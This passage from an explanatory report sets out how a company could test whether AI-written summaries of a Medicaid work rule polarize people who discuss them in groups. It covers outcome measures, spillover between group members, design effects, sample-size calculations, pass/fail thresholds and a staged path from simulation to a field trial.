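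*The Levers of Political Persuasion* randomly varied whether the AI used information about each participant, but everyone took part alone. An evaluation with group discussion could easily add the same variation before the discussion starts. A company that can't afford to test both versions should test the one its product will use.

### What to record

The evaluation needs several outcomes because a text can be harmless by one measure and divisive by another:

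| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Average opinion | The average rating in each type of group, with supporters and opponents of the rule reported separately |
| Dispersion | The standard deviation within each group and among everyone who read the same kind of text |
| Partisan gap | The distance between the average ratings of Democrats and Republicans |
| Affective polarization | Warmth towards each party, from 0 to 100 |
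| Group decision | The number of hours a month that the group thinks the rule should require |
| Who speaks | Each person's number of messages divided by the group's average |

The group should make its decision only after the last private survey, because members who knew earlier that they had to agree might change how they talk and how they answer. The decision is worth recording because, in Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, the division of money seemed to shift even where the level of agreement did not.

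Vuk and colleagues measure who speaks by dividing each member's message count by the group's average. If three members write 12, 6 and 3 messages, the average is 7 and their scores are 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4. These scores show who dominated the discussion but not what the members talked about, so the company should also count how often each of the summary's arguments comes up. Those counts could explain why one text polarizes more than another.

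A language model can do much of this counting, but people need to check its results on each measure separately. Li and colleagues compared their model's grades with human raters' grades on a sample of messages. Overall scores correlated at 0.70, but scores for respect towards groups correlated at only 0.05. Most messages score about the same on respect, so a model can agree with people on most of them and still miss the few that differ.

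If the texts were equally harmless and the six outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 26% chance of a significant difference on at least one outcome. The company should therefore choose a main outcome in advance. Stance extremity in like-minded groups is a good choice. When everyone starts on the same side, higher extremity usually means that the group has moved further in that direction. If groups of supporters and groups of opponents both do this, the two camps move apart.

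It isn't always harmful for people's views to become more extreme. The AI summary might explain more clearly that the rule exempts people who care for a child under 14, and some supporters might back the rule more strongly once they know this. A short factual quiz would help distinguish this from people becoming more certain without learning anything. Rising dispersion can also reflect real reconsideration, as Goyal and colleagues argue, and rank correlation helps detect this. The company should be most concerned if people become more extreme, keep their places in the ranking, dislike their opponents more, and score no better on the quiz.

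### When group members influence each other

Standard statistical methods assume that each person's answer depends only on what that person read, but this assumption fails once people talk to each other. Suppose one member of each three-person group reads the AI summary and the other two read the human-written one. The first member repeats a striking example from the AI summary, and all three become more extreme by the same amount. Comparing those who read the AI summary with those who didn't would show no effect, although the summary affected everyone.

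Economists face the same problem when they study medicine for parasitic worms. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) explains that people who take the medicine soon catch worms again from untreated neighbours. Treated people are therefore hardly better off than untreated people in the same village, even though treating the whole village works.

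The main comparison in the Medicaid test avoids this mistake because everyone in a group reads the same kind of text. But, like Li and colleagues' experiment, it can't measure spillover to people who never saw the AI text.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarizes a solution that Hudgens and Halloran proposed in 2008. The researcher randomly chooses what share of each group will receive the treatment, then randomly chooses which members will receive it. In the Medicaid test, either zero, one, or three members of each group would read the AI summary, and everyone else would read the human summary.

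These invented figures show the average rise in stance extremity from the first survey to the last:

| Members who read the AI summary | Rise among those who read it | Rise among the others | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One of three | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

The groups with one reader give four effects:

- **Direct effect.** Readers changed by 0.40 and the others in their groups by 0.36, a difference of 0.04.
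- **Spillover.** The others changed by 0.36, compared with 0.30 in groups where nobody read the AI summary, a difference of 0.06.
- **Total effect.** Readers changed by 0.40, compared with 0.30 in groups without the AI summary. The difference of 0.10 is the sum of the direct effect and the spillover.
- **Overall effect.** These groups changed by 0.37 on average, compared with 0.30, a difference of 0.07.

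When all three members of a group read the AI summary, the overall effect is 0.20. An analyst who only compared readers with non-readers in the same groups would report 0.04.

The method needs a simplifying assumption because each person in a group of three could respond differently to each of the eight possible combinations of who reads the AI summary. Researchers usually assume that only the number of readers matters, which is doubtful in a discussion, where a talkative reader may have more influence than a quiet one. Baird and colleagues make the weaker assumption that average outcomes depend only on the share of people who read the summary, even if individual outcomes depend on who those readers are. Choosing the readers at random makes this more reasonable, since talkative people are then no more likely to be chosen than quiet ones. In mixed groups, the company should still report separately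 what happened when the reader was the outnumbered member.

Measuring spillover also requires a larger test. If the company is comparing groups with three readers to an equal number with none, adding the same number of groups with one reader means it needs 50% more groups in total to keep the main comparison as precise. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives methods for planning such an experiment.

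### How many groups the test needs

Talking also makes members' opinions more alike, so three people from one group provide less information than three who have never met. The intraclass correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 if members of the same group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. For groups of *m* people, the required sample grows by a factor called the design effect:

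design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With the same number of participants, many small groups provide more information than a few large ones. If ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1.4 in groups of three, so 600 people provide about as much information as 429 independent ones. In groups of 12, the design effect is 3.2, and 600 people provide about as much information as 188.

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of ρ are between 0 and 0.2 in practice, though the range is wide. ρ could be higher in discussion groups if their members reach agreement. If everyone in a group ended with the same opinion, ρ would be 1 and a group of three would count as one person.

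Calculating the sample size is harder when some participants are in groups and others read alone. *Sample Size Calculations for Partially Clustered Trials* (Lange, Kasza and colleagues, 2025) provides formulas for medical trials with a similar mixture, such as twins and single babies. But the formulas assume that the treatment works equally well for both. The Medicaid test is meant to find out whether the summary affects people in groups differently, so these formulas can't determine its sample size.

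Li and colleagues' results give a more direct estimate. In like-minded groups, stance extremity on a scale from 0 to 3 rose by 0.12 points less during discussion after the chatbot than after the video, with a p-value of 0.30. A p-value of 0.30 means that the difference was about 1.04 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate:

0.12 / 1.04 ≈ 0.116

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.12 at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs a standard error of about

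0.12 / (1.96 + 0.84) ≈ 0.043

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so the test needs more groups by a factor of

(0.116 / 0.043)² ≈ 7.3

Li and colleagues had 88 like-minded groups, with 264 people in total. The new test would need about 640 groups, or about 1,900 people. This calculation scales up whole groups of the same size, so it needs no further adjustment for the design effect.

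The estimate is approximate. The 88 groups were spread across three conditions, only two of which were compared. The Medicaid test also has three main conditions (a human summary, a shared AI summary and personal AI summaries), so the total needs no adjustment for the number of conditions. A test of one AI version against the human summary would need about two-thirds as many groups, or roughly 430. The company would need more groups if the 20 summaries of each kind had very different effects. It would also need more if people who read alone also changed their answers between the second and third surveys, because it would have to subtract that change, which adds error.

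Making two comparisons with the human summary also creates two chances of a false positive. Parisi and colleagues planned for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Doing the same here would raise the number of like-minded groups needed by about a fifth, to nearly 780.

An evaluation needs far fewer participants if it forms like-minded groups on purpose. Li and colleagues wanted mixed groups, so fewer than a quarter of their groups were like-minded. Repeating their procedure until it produced 640 like-minded groups would take about 8,600 people.

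Cost is still a reasonable objection. Li and colleagues paid $20 an hour for sessions of about 30 minutes, so paying 1,900 people at that rate would cost about $19,000. Mixed groups would double that. Neither figure includes bonuses, recruitment fees, staff, or participants who read alone or only answer surveys. A company couldn't run this test on every answer its chatbot gives, but it could afford to test a few disputed topics before launching a feature that will show summaries to millions of people.

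The company could also use each group more than once. Parisi and colleagues had every group complete three rounds under different conditions, so they could compare the same group across conditions. In the Medicaid test, each group could discuss two policies, one with an AI summary and one with a human summary. This would at least halve the number of groups needed if the two discussions didn't affect each other. But a quarrel in the first discussion could affect the second. Each session would also last longer, so the company would save more on recruitment than on pay.

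### What would count as a failure

The company should decide before the test how much extra polarization is too much. There is no natural limit, but 0.12 points is a reasonable place to start. That is about the average change if one person in eight moved a full point further from the midpoint and everyone else stayed put. A summary that added 0.12 points would also make ordinary polarization about a third worse, since polarization in Li and colleagues' like-minded groups rose 0.36 points after the video.

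With a standard error of 0.043, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.084 points on either side of the estimate. The company could apply this rule to the difference between AI and human summaries in like-minded groups:

| Result | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is above 0 | Fail | Estimate of 0.11, interval from 0.03 to 0.19 |
| The whole interval is below 0.12 | Pass | Estimate of 0.02, interval from −0.06 to 0.10 |
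| The interval includes both 0 and 0.12 | Undecided | Estimate of 0.06, interval from −0.02 to 0.14 |

The last row matters because a lack of statistical significance doesn't show that a text is safe. If every result without a significant difference passed, a company could pass by testing very few groups. Under the table's rule, a small test would usually be undecided. With about 640 like-minded groups, a summary that truly made no difference would have an 80% chance of passing, and one that added 0.12 would have an 80% chance of failing.

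If a summary polarizes people who discuss it but did not polarize people who read it alone, that is direct evidence that single-reader tests can miss this harm. An ordinary evaluation could have caught the problem if the summary had also polarized people who read it alone.

Passing the test for extremity shouldn't be enough by itself. Mixed groups might become more hostile, or the AI summary might shift the groups' decisions without making anyone more extreme. If the company finds a clear effect of either kind, it should investigate and repeat the test, because an effect could appear by chance when many outcomes are measured.

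If developers are judged only on polarization, they have an incentive to produce summaries so vague that nobody can argue about them. The quiz guards against this by measuring how much people learn from a summary, which should be at least as much as they learn from the human-written one.

The company also needs evidence that its test can detect a polarizing text. It could give some like-minded groups a summary that contains only their own side's arguments. If these groups became no more extreme than the control groups, the discussions may have been too short or too polite, and a pass for the ordinary summary would be weak evidence that it doesn't polarize groups. The one-sided summary should contain only true statements, and participants should see the missing arguments afterwards.

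### From simulation to a field trial

The company should start with simulated groups because they are cheap, but it should not judge a summary safe from simulation alone. It should then test on people both the summaries that look most worrying in simulation and a random sample of the others, to estimate how many harmful summaries the simulation misses.

The company should choose texts by the agents' final opinions rather than by how heated their conversations look. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, adding one rule increased discussion among simulated participants, but the results did not support the prediction that polarization would increase.

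The next step is to test groups of people, starting with a pilot of perhaps 50 groups. The pilot would give a rough estimate of how similar members become and how many people leave, and the company could then adjust the size of the main test. Some developers already have the skills to run such tests. Researchers at Google DeepMind ran both Li and colleagues' and Parisi and colleagues' experiments. But these were research projects, and the models that Parisi and colleagues compared were already in wide use. A release test would have to happen early enough for the company to change or withdraw the feature.

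If the summary passes, the company could introduce it gradually as a field trial. When someone asked about the Medicaid rule, some existing group chats would get the AI summary and others would get the human-written one. Members who agreed to take part would answer short surveys over several months, so researchers wouldn't need to read their private messages. The trial would study friends, relatives and colleagues who keep talking to each other, rather than strangers who talk for ten minutes in a laboratory.

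Many people belong to several chats, so effects could spread from one chat to another. The company should assign chats that share members to the same text, just as the experiment with movable groups assigned whole sessions.

A field trial also needs far more people, because many members of a chat will never read the summary. If only one person in five is affected, directly or through someone else, an average effect of 0.12 shrinks to 0.024. Detecting an effect one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many groups, which would be impractical in a laboratory but may be possible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

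The company should apply the same kind of rule as before, but with a lower limit because the summary won't reach everyone. It should also decide in advance to withdraw the summaries before the trial ends if, after a month, hostility is clearly higher in the chats with AI summaries than in the others.
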